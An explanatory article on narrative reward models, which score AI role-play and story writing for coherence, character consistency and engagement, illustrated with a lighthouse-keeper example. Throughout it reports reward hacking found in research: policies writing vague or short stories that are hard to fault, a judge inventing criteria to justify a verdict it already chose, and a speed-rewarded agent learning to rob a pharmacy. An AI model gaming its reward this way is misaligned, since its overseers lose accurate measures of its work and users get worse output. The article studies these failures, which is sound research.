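# Narrative reward models: scoring coherence, character and engagement in interactive AI agents, and what those scores may optimise for

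## What a narrative reward model is

A narrative reward model scores an AI agent's behaviour as part of a story. The score may reflect whether events follow from one another, whether a character stays in character, whether the user finds the exchange engaging, or some mix of these. Developers use such scores to train and select role-playing characters, game characters, companion chatbots and programs that write fiction.

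Suppose that in an interactive story set in a lighthouse, the user plays a smuggler and a language model plays Maren, the keeper. In Maren's written description, the navy left her brother to drown, and she has not lit the lamp for a navy ship since. The user bursts in and says that a navy cutter is on the rocks and Maren must light the lamp. The software generates two candidate replies. In the first, Maren keeps her hand off the lamp, tells the user about her brother and asks who is aboard. In the second, she lights the lamp at once and tells the user that nobody has ever understood her so well. The first reply fits her history and leaves open whether she will light the lamp. The second starts the rescue, and some users would enjoy it more. A narrative reward model has to reduce this comparison to one number for each reply.

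Maren's description is a character profile, a written account of the identity, history, traits and relationships that the agent must portray. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the language model receives before the conversation starts. The policy is the model that produces Maren's words and that training changes. The reward model is a separate model that takes in the profile, the conversation so far and one reply, and outputs a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build one, which is to add a small final layer to a language model that outputs a single number. An LLM judge does a similar job without the extra layer. The developer gives a language model instructions on how to judge and asks it for a verdict or a rating.

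*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests role-play reward models with items of the same form as the lighthouse example. Each item consists of two dialogues with the same profile and history that differ only in the character's last reply. The reward model passes if it gives the higher score to the reply human annotators preferred.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators who give marks out of ten for something like emotional tone tend to use the scale inconsistently, so most reward models learn from comparisons. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a single underlying strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

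$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If Maren's first reply scores 2 and her second scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the scale has no cutoff above which a story counts as good.

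For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reply people chose. The penalty is 0.31 if they chose Maren's first reply and 1.31 if they chose the second. The program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty, making a larger adjustment when the penalty is higher. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score replies no annotator has seen. Because it gives each reply a single score, a reply that is faithful to Maren but slow can get the same score as one that is lively but out of character, and a reader can't tell from the score which qualities produced it.

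### Two uses of a score

The simpler use is best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used this method at Chai Research, a company whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They usually set N to four. Going from four candidates to eight lengthened the average conversation by a further 6.9% but doubled the cost of generating each reply, and they stayed with four. Delay also worked against the gain, since conversations became about 3% shorter when they deliberately added one second of waiting time.

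Best-of-N selection leaves the policy's weights alone. If all four candidates are poor, the user gets the least poor one. Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves, so that the policy produces high-scoring replies more often in the first place. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For one prompt, the policy generates a group of replies and the reward model scores each of them. These scores can be any real number, so developers sometimes rescale them first; *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) passes them through a sigmoid function to bring them between 0 and 1. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far the reply stands above or below its own group:

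$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four replies from Maren receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first reply more probable and the last one less probable, and does not directly raise or lower the probability of the middle two. Lambert describes a common safeguard, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy made before training.

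*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Four dull story replies with rewards of 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10 therefore also yield +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best of a dull group gets as large an advantage as the best of a good one, and a gap of 0.01, which may be only noise in the reward model, counts as much as a gap of 0.3. If the reward model has a consistent quirk, such as scoring florid prose too highly, GRPO will train the policy towards it. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve its purpose.

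### Where the scores come from

Narrative rewards come from human rankings, LLM judges that follow a rubric (a written list of criteria), and logs of what users do.

Ding and colleagues had annotators read a character profile and the dialogue so far, then rank five candidate replies from best to worst. Each ranking gives ten pairs, and each pair can go into the Bradley-Terry formula. About 35,000 annotated conversations yielded some 205,000 pairs after filtering. Under the guidelines, annotators should mark a reply as worst if, among other faults, it contradicts the context, forgets the character's identity or halts the conversation. They should usually penalise replies of more than about 80 words if they ramble. When all five replies are mediocre, they should pick the one "most conducive to continuing the dialogue". So a preference for keeping the conversation going can enter a reward model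 through the instructions to annotators, even if nobody counts messages.

An LLM judge replaces the annotators with a model that follows a prompt. To have a comparison for their own reward model, Ding and colleagues prompted a judge to give an impartial expert evaluation and listed seven factors, including character consistency, plot progression and "dialogue attractiveness". Because a judge may favour whichever reply comes first, they ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. According to Lambert, many developers now use LLM judges to create preference data. The quality of the criteria then depends on the prompt, and its author can change them by editing a sentence.

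Labels can also come from user logs, without annotators or a rubric. Irvine and colleagues had 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. In one version of the labels, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. In another, it counted unless the user pressed the button to request a different reply. A third used the star ratings that the app occasionally requested. The reward model learned to predict these labels from the text. Such labels are easy to collect in large numbers, but they record what people did, which is only one meaning of "engagement".

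### Teaching an agent with stories is something else

Some researchers have used stories to teach agents acceptable behaviour, which is easily confused with scoring an agent's behaviour as a story. The best-known system that teaches with stories is Quixote, from the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) explains it with the example of a robot that has to fetch a prescription from a pharmacy as quickly as possible. If the robot is rewarded only for speed, it will learn to rob the pharmacy and run, because that is faster than waiting in line and paying.

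Quixote takes its reward from example stories about how people go to the pharmacy. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, tested it in a small simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. They wrote 213 stories and merged them into a branching tree of 827 events. Each time the agent moved to the next event in the tree, it earned a reward of 10, weighted by the share of stories that contained the event. It lost a point for anything else. The tree also tracked progress so the agent could not keep collecting the same reward by walking in and out of a building. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent withdrew money, bought the medicine and went home. Human viewers found it more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for coming home with the medicine.

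When Harrison and colleagues deleted the money-withdrawal event or either of the two medicine-buying events, the agent went back to stealing because stealing took fewer steps. Deleting any other single event did not cause this.

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) needed only one example story. The program turns the story into a set of simple facts, such as "you drink coffee", and keeps a similar set for the game world. The agent earns extra reward whenever its actions add a fact to the game world that also appears in the story. In a text game about getting to work, the ordinary agent won in about 7 steps. An agent given a story about breakfast and a shower took about 16, because it stopped to do such things, but it won just as often. Other agents learned from stories about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum. Depending on the character, between 58% and 73% of viewers could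 pick out the agent that had learned from the matching story.

That last experiment comes close to rewarding character consistency. Still, in both systems the story is there to teach the agent, and the reward measures how well the agent's actions match it. Neither system scores the quality of the resulting episode as fiction. An agent that queues, pays and goes home has behaved well but produced a dull story, and a narrative reward model might well give a higher score to a gripping robbery.

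### From game planners to language-model characters

Narrative rewards are older than today's chatbots. Designers of interactive games had long used planners, also called drama managers, to decide what happens next in response to the player. Nelson and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to these planners in 2006. This method needs a lot of data, so researchers typically relied on simulated players.

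Rowe, Mott and Lester (2014), in *Optimizing Player Experience in Interactive Narrative Planning*, used data from real players. Their game, Crystal Island, is a science mystery in which school pupils look for the source of a disease on a remote island. At certain points the planner chose, for example, how much a sick scientist would reveal about her symptoms or whether the player would get a hint. During data collection it chose at random, which gave the researchers about 10,000 choices and the outcomes of 402 players. From these they could calculate which choices led to which results.

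They then compared three rewards, based on how much the player had learned about microbiology, how present the player reported feeling in the game world, and whether the player solved the mystery. The choice of reward strongly affected what the planner did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, planners built for different rewards agreed at only 0.22 to 0.35. When the researchers kept the reward for learning and changed how heavily the planner discounted later rewards, agreement was as high as 0.94. The calculated advantage over a random planner was statistically significant for learning and for solving the mystery, but not for presence, the measure closest to immersion.

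A planner of this sort picks from a short list of options that human writers prepared, but a language model can produce any reply, so its reward model has to score text that nobody wrote in advance. The Chai chatbot of 2023 was an early large-scale case. Irvine and colleagues had further trained its language model on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. By the end of 2025, Ding and colleagues were training reward models specifically for role-play, with separate tests for narrative, scene changes, consistency and attractiveness.

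### Why there is no answer key

A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with a known one, or run code against a set of tests. Lambert calls training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and GRPO has been most popular for this kind of training. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) argues that applying the method to preferences creates a mismatch, because a preference ranks one response against another without establishing that either is correct.

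Judging a story is mostly a matter of preference. Ding and colleagues write that narrative coherence, emotional tone and engagement have no objective ground truth and no consistent scoring criteria. Some parts of a story can be checked. If Maren's brother drowned, a reply in which he walks in is a mistake, unless the story has prepared for his return. But no test can determine whether Maren should light the lamp now or make the user wait. Annotators who like slow drama and users who want a quick rescue could produce two reward models that rank her replies in opposite orders, with no objective way to show that either model was wrong.

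## Scoring whether a story holds together

Coherence is agreement among a story's events, facts and causes, and it can fail at three levels. Sentences have to connect, so that the reader can tell who "she" is, where the scene has moved and why one remark follows another. Events in the plot need causes. If Maren lights the lamp for the navy after years of refusing, something in the story must have changed her mind. Facts about the story world have to persist. If the only stairs to the lamp room collapsed an hour ago, Maren can't climb them unless someone has repaired them.

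A reply in which Maren climbs the collapsed stairs is incoherent but may still be fluent, because fluency only requires smooth, grammatical sentences. Quality is broader than coherence. "Maren refused. The cutter sank. She went to bed." is coherent, but few readers would want to read more of it.

### Liars, mysteries and vague stories

If coherence is defined as the absence of contradictions, the definition has to apply only to what the story establishes as true. A character's word doesn't establish anything on its own, so an unreliable narrator can contradict the facts without making the story incoherent. Suppose Maren says she has no oil left, and the user later finds ten full barrels in the cellar. The two passages disagree, but the story is coherent because Maren lied.

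Deliberate mysteries are harder to score. If a lamp lights itself on the third night, a judge scoring that turn can't distinguish a mystery the writer plans to explain from a mistake by a writer who forgot that nobody was upstairs. *Lost in Stories* (2026), which tests long stories written by language models, treats every passage as either consistent or contradictory. It acknowledges in its limitations section that this doesn't separate real errors from surprise endings or information held back on purpose. That adds some noise to a test, but the same flaw in a reward given at every turn would teach the policy to explain everything immediately.

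A story can also avoid contradictions by saying almost nothing, as in "Something happened at the lighthouse. Afterwards things were different, and Maren felt it." Later sentences are unlikely to contradict this, so a score that only subtracts points for contradictions would give it full marks, even though it has no chain of cause and effect to check for consistency. A usable definition of coherence therefore requires a story to describe definite events and facts that agree with each other.

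### Learning from pairs of stories

One approach is to collect pairs of stories, label the better one and let a reward model work out what the better ones have in common. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *STORYALIGN*, did this with about 100,000 pairs, of which roughly 46,000 started from human writing:

- For about 6,000 pairs, they took two human-written stories of a similar kind from Douban, a Chinese website, and had a language model write a premise that could have led to both. The story with more readers counted as better.
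- For about 30,000, the better story was a human original and the worse one was a language model's deliberately damaged rewrite, with a changed ending, for example, or a broken chain of causes.
- For about 10,000, two language models continued the same opening. One of them could see how the human author had continued, and its version counted as better.

In the remaining pairs, language models wrote both stories. Either a larger model picked the better one, or the story by the larger model counted as better. Most of the labels therefore rest on an assumption or a model's opinion, without a reader having compared the two stories. Xia and colleagues checked the assumptions behind the rewrites and the guided continuations on 20 samples each.

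StoryReward, a reward model trained on the pairs, takes a premise and a story and outputs one score. StoryRMB, the benchmark built to test it, has 1,133 premises with four stories each. A model passes an item if it gives the highest score to the story that human annotators chose or confirmed as best, so guessing would yield 25%. The better of two StoryReward versions reached 75.0%, and the best existing model, GPT-4o acting as an LLM judge, reached 66.3%. Several general-purpose reward models scored below 25%. In 509 of the items, the best story is the only human-written one, and existing models did much worse on these because they tended to score machine-written stories higher.

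StoryReward got 77.5% right on the 265 items where coherence was the best story's main advantage. The researchers then replaced one type of training pair at a time with ordinary machine-written pairs. Replacing the readership pairs raised accuracy on the coherence items to 82.3% but lowered accuracy on the creativity items from 78.8% to 70.4%. Replacing the damaged rewrites lowered coherence accuracy to 73.4%. These are single comparisons, but they make sense because a story can be popular for many reasons, while a story with a deliberately broken plot differs from the original mainly in its plot.

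StoryReward can also learn features unrelated to coherence. An early version was trained on pairs that always ranked a human original above a machine-written story. Its accuracy on StoryRMB was below 30%, probably because it had learned to recognise superficial marks of human prose. The final version still favours stories that mix very short and very long sentences, and the stories it prefers do this even more than the ones people chose.

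Readers cannot detect such habits from a single number. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes out its reasons before it gives a verdict, as part of a framework called Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling (RLCS). The model reads the character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of what should happen next and two possible continuations. It then analyses both continuations for coherence, originality, emotional engagement and fidelity to the characters, and picks the better one.

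Professional screenwriters had labelled more than 4,000 pairs for this purpose, but without giving reasons. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the reasons, showing it each pair in both orders. They kept an analysis only if its verdict was the same both times and matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed, and the reward model was first trained to imitate the analyses of these pairs. It was then trained with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on further pairs where several strong models agreed, earning +1 for picking the right winner and −1 for the wrong one. Training gave mistakes more weight when the model was confident, and correct answers less.

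The largest version agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 60.0%, and a conventional reward model with a single score agreed on 54.1%. The written reasons may well have helped, but StoryReward also outputs a single score, so the conventional model's low figure doesn't show that a single score can't work.

To train a story writer, the framework picks one story at random from each group as a reference and scores the others +1 if they beat it or −1 if they don't. In 300 comparisons, people preferred the resulting stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time and preferred Gemini's 25.4% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a writer with the same method but the conventional reward model, and the version trained with written reasons beat it in 62.7% of comparisons.

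Training did not reward the reasons themselves. An analysis could praise an inconsistent plot as consistent and still receive +1, provided it named the right winner. The 68% measures agreement about which story is better overall, not how often the model notices a contradiction. The stories used to train the writer were excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, which leaves little room for a contradiction to develop.

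### Writing the criteria down first

A developer can define coherence and ask an LLM judge to apply the definition, instead of inferring coherence from preferences. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov. He says a narrative has five stages: an initial balance, a disruption, someone's recognition of the disruption, an attempt to deal with it, and a new balance. In the lighthouse example, the lamp has been dark for years, a cutter hits the rocks, Maren hears of it, she does something about it, and life there settles into a new order.

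The task was to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after one of its facts had changed. In one example, two classmates who secretly like each other get married, and the model has to write a new ending for a version in which they secretly hate each other. A good ending had to be logical, meaning that nothing contradicted the story's own rules; rational, meaning that every part connected to the rest; and complete, meaning that it kept the key stages of the original. An ending in which the classmates never speak again is logical but incomplete. The overall grade was the lowest of the three, so completeness couldn't make up for a contradiction.

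During training, a policy wrote 16 endings to each story, and GRPO reinforced the ones the judge scored highest. To save time, the judge gave each ending one overall score from 1 to 3 instead of running three separate checks. In other runs, the reward was based on how many of Todorov's stages the story contained. Gemini 3 Flash then graded the results on the full criteria. Llama 3.1 8B started at 2.08 out of 3. Imitating human-written endings brought it to 2.26, and the reward for stages brought it to 2.55. The human endings scored 2.81.

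Another run produced something close to the vague story. Liu and colleagues changed the overall mark to a five-point scale, hoping that finer distinctions would help GRPO. Gemini then rated Llama's endings more logical and more rational than the human ones, but their completeness score fell from 2.53 to 2.06, and their overall grade ended slightly below the untrained model's. The policy had learned to write endings that were hard to fault but left out parts of the plot.

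There is little human evidence behind these results. Two of the paper's authors annotated 200 stories to check the judges and found only 15 and 9 of them illogical, so the check included few contradictions for the judges to detect. No human graded the stories the trained models wrote. The stories are also so short that a model has little earlier material to contradict.

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, applied a written rubric to stories of up to 4,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge during training, read each story and scored it on 16 dimensions. Six of them add points, for example for plot and pacing or depth of character. Ten subtract points, and one of these covers contradictions and confusion about the point of view. Two open-ended items can add or subtract a little more. The story's raw score is

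$$s = P - N + B - D$$

where $P$ is the sum of the positive dimensions (at most 100), $N$ the sum of the penalties (at most 151), and $B$ and $D$ the open-ended bonus and deduction (at most 8 each). The training program divides the result by 108, the highest possible score, and deducts further points for repetition and for missing the requested length.

The other ingredient is a human-written story. For each prompt, the policy writes five stories, and the program adds the human one as a sixth. The human story's advantage is

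$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r^*$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's five rewards, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. If the five rewards average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the human story gets 0.70, its advantage is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. Plain GRPO can only reinforce the best of what the policy wrote, even if the whole group is dull. With the human story in the group, the policy also moves towards something better than it can yet write.

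Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,388 stories from published anthologies, for just under $500. The model's rubric score, as judged by GPT-5.4, rose from 18.5 to 52.1, compared with 68.7 for human stories. Most of this gain came from the rubric, since training without the human stories reached 49.7. The human stories helped more when the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, raising the score from 37.7 to 44.1. Each training result comes from a single run.

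Two people who rated 60 stories without knowing which model had written them preferred the trained model to the original in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. They also kept finding contradictory details. One rater complained of "logical incoherence throughout" a story about a hacker on a date, which an automatic judge had given 15 out of 20 for coherence. The rubric adds up the scores for different qualities, so a distinctive voice can make up for some contradictions. Liu and colleagues' rule that the lowest grade counts would prevent this.

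### When the user can act

All four systems score text that a model wrote without interruption, but in an interactive story the user might interrupt by announcing that she took the key to the lamp room yesterday, or by trying to skip to the morning after the wreck. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this, NCP-Bench ("narrative commitment preservation"), built from the plots of 100 films. Nobody has yet used it as a reward, but it shows what a reward for coherence would have to measure.

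Each film comes with a list of facts that are true at the start (about 17 on average), an ordered list of plot steps (about 15) and a set of commitments (about 12). A commitment can be a condition that must hold for part of the story, such as the player staying undercover until someone exposes them. It can require one event to come before another, or it can be a goal the story has to reach. One language model narrates. Another plays one of the film's characters and tries to break the story, using only what that character could know. After each reply from the narrator, an automatic audit goes through these steps:

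1. It checks whether the reply contradicts a listed fact, breaks a commitment or ignores what the player did. The narrator may block an action, but has to acknowledge it and explain the outcome.
2. If it finds a conflict, it checks again, to weed out false alarms. A confirmed conflict ends the run.
3. If there is no conflict, it adds new lasting facts to the list and marks outdated ones as no longer true.
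4. It records whether the story has completed its current plot step and which commitments it has fulfilled.

A run succeeds when the story reaches all its goals, and it stops after 100 turns if it hasn't. In the *Iron Man* story, the hero starts without armour, so the run also ends if the player says "I activate my armour and fly away" and the narrator describes the take-off.

Ma and colleagues tested six models as narrators. The best, GPT-5.2, still had 42% of its stories intact after 20 turns.

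| Narrator | Average length of a run (turns) | Share of plot steps completed | Runs with a fact conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% |

Newer models have come out since, so these numbers don't show what the best current narrators can do. The task is possible, at least for a person who knows it well. One author narrated *Iron Man* against the same kind of hostile player and completed all 13 plot steps in 19 turns without a conflict.

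The hostile player explains only part of the difficulty. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's runs lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, but most still ended in a conflict. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the conflicts either, because the narrator's prompt listed the current facts and commitments at every turn. In a story based on *Alien*, the list placed Captain Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator put him in a doorway without explaining how he got there.

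Some of the conflicts are not failures of coherence, though. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the audit flagged a conflict when Indiana Jones complained about snakes, because the plot does not reveal his phobia until a later scene. A reader who didn't know the film would have noticed nothing wrong. NCP-Bench measures how closely a story follows its author's plan as well as whether it is consistent with itself, so 42% probably makes coherence look worse than it is.

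### Old promises and empty stories

If the risk of a conflict were the same at every turn, 42% survival after 20 turns would mean that each reply had about a 4% chance of breaking the story. A reward model that scored GPT-5.2's replies one at a time would pass about 96 out of 100, even though 58% of the stories would be broken by turn 20.

The reward model might miss the other four as well. Suppose that on turn 3 Maren swears on her brother's grave never to reveal the smugglers' cove, and on turn 53 she gives a navy officer directions to it. A judge that sees only the latest exchange will rate her reply as clear, lively and helpful. Even a judge with better taste or reasoning would miss the contradiction, because the promise isn't in its input.

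The obvious remedy is to show the judge more of the conversation. Reading all of it takes more computation with every turn, while a summary may leave out an important detail. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave a GPT-4o-mini narrator a memory system that condenses earlier events. The share of runs with broken commitments fell from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. They suspect that the summaries made it less clear what the player had done.

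A list of facts avoids this, since a promise made on turn 3 is still listed in one short sentence on turn 53. Because characters can lie, the audit is also instructed not to record a statement as fact just because a character said it. Where a game has explicit rules, part of the check can be mechanical. *RPGBENCH*, which tests how well language models run text-based role-playing games, keeps events and game states in a structured form and checks objectively whether the model follows the rules and updates the variables. Maren's barrels of oil would then be a number that goes down each time she fills the lamp.

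In prose, the quality of the list depends on the model that keeps it, and so would any reward based on the list. Human experts reviewed an audit of 100 runs narrated by GPT-4o-mini and disputed only four of the fact conflicts reported in it. But a stricter auditor, GPT-5.2, found conflicts in all 100 of that narrator's runs, while the standard auditor found none in five of them.

Better memory doesn't fix a story that avoids specifics, and a list of facts may even favour one. The auditor adds a fact only when the text clearly supports it, so a narrator that mostly describes atmosphere adds little to the list and has little to contradict later. GPT-5.2's run of *Iron Man* lasted 73 turns and completed one plot step out of 13. Nobody had trained it to last longer on this test, so it wasn't gaming a reward. But if a developer rewarded only the number of turns a story lasted, that run would score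 far better than the author's 19-turn story, which completed the whole plot.

Rajendhran and colleagues had the same problem in training. Short stories scored too high because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find faults. To correct for this, they multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks with the square root of the length, so a story a quarter as long as requested gets half the reward. In their tests, Gemma 4 26B-A4B had slightly fewer coherence problems than their own model when the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, but it wrote only about a quarter of the requested length.

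Length is a crude measure of whether a story commits to definite events, because a model can write 12,000 vague words. Completeness and plot progress are closer measures, but both need a plot that someone has written in advance, and both would penalise a user who leads the story somewhere better. An open-ended chat with Maren has no list of steps to complete, so a developer who wants definite events there has to ask a judge whether enough has happened, which is again a matter of taste.

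## Scoring whether a character stays in character

Character consistency means that what a character says, knows, wants and does agrees with the profile and with the character's history in the story. Researchers divide it up in different ways, but most of their lists come down to five parts:

- Facts: Maren's brother drowned, so she can't mention the letter he sent last week.
- Knowledge limits: Maren has never left the coast, so she can't describe the streets of the smuggler's home town.
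- Voice: if her profile gives her short, blunt sentences, a flowery speech is wrong even when everything in it is true.
- Values: she blames the navy for her brother's death and wouldn't call the admiral's decision wise.
- Behaviour: she may say all the right things about the navy and still get this wrong by lighting the lamp for the first cutter that asks.

A reply can fail on character consistency without failing on coherence, and vice versa. Suppose the user asks why the lamp is dark, and Maren gives a cheerful lecture on the navy's proud record of rescues at sea. The lecture contradicts no event in the story, so the story is still coherent, but the lecture is out of character for Maren. If she instead growls that the navy can drown and slams the door in the face of an officer who sailed away an hour ago, she is in character but the scene is incoherent.

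### Trained scorers

CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play test with 77 characters, scores replies on twelve measures. Five measure consistency: whether the reply draws on what the character knows, gets that knowledge right, avoids invented details, and fits the character's actions and way of speaking. The test comes with a reward model, CharacterRM, which outputs scores without explanations.

*R4* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that CharacterRM is much less reliable for minor characters than for main ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its consistency with human judgement was 0.87 for main characters and 0.61 for minor ones. Its scores were also less stable for minor characters, with a variance of 14.0, compared with 2.1 for main characters. Background material about the character raised consistency with human judgement from 0.70 to 0.79. CharacterRM probably does worse on minor characters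 because its underlying language model was trained on a great deal of text about famous characters and little about obscure ones. A character that a user invented, like Maren, would be at least as obscure.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, tried to get more out of a limited number of human comparisons. The usual Bradley-Terry penalty depends only on the gap between two scores, so it treats an obvious choice between two replies in the same way as a very close one. ChARM adds a margin $M$ that differs from pair to pair:

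$$\text{penalty} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - M), \qquad M = L(y_l) - L(y_w)$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply that annotators preferred, $y_l$ is the other reply, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are their scores, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The reward model can still generate text, and $L(y)$ measures how unlikely it is to generate reply $y$. $M$ is large when the model is much more likely to generate the preferred reply than the other one.

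For a pair with a score gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 with no margin, 0.69 if $M$ is 1, and 0.13 if $M$ is −1. The model therefore learns more from pairs where its own assessment of the role-play agrees with the annotators', and less from pairs where it disagrees. This helps if the disagreement comes from annotation errors, but if the annotators were right about an unusual character, the model learns less from the pairs that would best correct it.

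ChARM also trains on pairs of replies that no human has labelled. Fang and colleagues first trained a model on 4,873 expert comparisons for consistency, then had it score the unlabelled pairs and added each pair's score gap to the margin. Pairs with a high total went into the training data, and pairs in the middle waited for a later round. For pairs with a low total, the researchers made the worse reply clearly worse by having a language model write it less fluently, removing gestures and tone, or swapping in a different character's profile, so that Hermione answered in place of Snape. Removing gestures may teach the reward model to prefer expressive characters, which would count against a Maren who is meant to be terse and reserved.

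They tested the consistency model on characters from the training data and on new ones:

| Reward model | Agreement with human choices, familiar characters | New characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| With the margin | 73.8% | 63.4% |
| With the margin and unlabelled pairs | 74.4% | 64.4% |

The ordinary model's accuracy on new characters was close to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the margin and the accompanying training, which keeps the model able to write role-play. The unlabelled pairs added about one point. In a separate experiment that started from 4,800 labelled pairs, one round of adding unlabelled data raised average accuracy on consistency from 63.4% to 64.4%, but after three more rounds it had fallen to 63.8%.

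Fang and colleagues then used ChARM's scores to train policies with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. On CharacterEval, the consistency score of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 3.03 to 3.44 with ChARM's scores, and to 3.25 with scores from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with the Bradley-Terry scores lowered the general conversation score from 3.69 to 3.57, while training with ChARM's raised it to 3.79.

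### Rewards that a program can check

A program can't tell whether a reply sounds like Maren, but it can check whether the policy thought about the right part of her profile. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, built a reward on this idea. Before replying, the policy has to name which of ten elements of the character matter at this moment, such as knowledge, style, worldview or emotion, and describe them. It earns three rewards:

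1. The first is for naming exactly the elements given in a prepared answer.
2. The second is for describing them in words that overlap with the prepared description.
3. The third is for writing a reply whose words overlap with a reference reply.

The three rewards vary from one kind of character to another, so the program rescales each reward within groups of similar characters before adding them up. Otherwise, easy characters would dominate the training.

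Word overlap is easy to compute but crude. A common measure, BLEU-1, takes the share of words in the new reply that also appear in a reference reply, and lowers the score if the new reply is shorter. If the reference is "I will not light it", then "I will light it", which means the opposite, scores 0.78, while "The lamp stays dark" scores 0. Tang and colleagues use overlap only as loose guidance. The reward levelled off during training without approaching a perfect match, so the policy did not simply copy the references. Still, removing this reward lowered the average result more than removing the reward for naming the right elements.

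Training on 650 examples from CharacterBench, a larger role-play test, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on that test from 3.73 to 3.83. Memory of earlier conversation improved most, from 3.94 to 4.44, and factual accuracy rose from 2.36 to 2.69. Some scores fell slightly, including the one for how human the character seems. On SocialBench, which supplied no training examples, the average rose from 0.73 to 0.77.

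These checks cover what the policy writes before it answers. Maren could correctly note that her hatred of the navy matters here, describe it in the expected words, and then light the lamp. Only her score for overlap with the reference reply would drop, and as the example shows, it may not drop by much.

### Judges that write their own criteria

*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model, HER-RM, that reads the conversation and two possible replies and writes three to five criteria for the scene. It then compares the replies on each criterion and picks a winner or declares a tie. The prompt on Hugging Face's *HER RM 32B* page instructs the model to look first for flaws, such as contradictions or out-of-character behaviour, and to use positive criteria only where they distinguish the two replies.

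For Maren, it might write that she must not forgive the navy without a reason and wouldn't open up to a smuggler she has just met. A fixed list might only include emotional warmth, in which case the reply where she tells the user that nobody has ever understood her so well could score highest.

Du and colleagues tested several ways of judging replies on 4,739 expert-labelled pairs. When the judge used general criteria and scored each reply separately, it agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Criteria written for the scene raised this to 86%, comparing the two replies raised it to 88%, and written reasoning raised it to 93%. On another test of 800 pairs, however, the trained model reached only 74%, so the 93% probably overstates how good the reward is.

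Written criteria can also stop influencing the judge's choice of winner. In one training run, the judge increasingly rated the same reply better on every criterion, until only 6% of its verdicts were split across criteria. It had apparently learned to pick a winner first and then fill in the criteria to match. With a more balanced mix of training pairs, about 70% of verdicts remained split.

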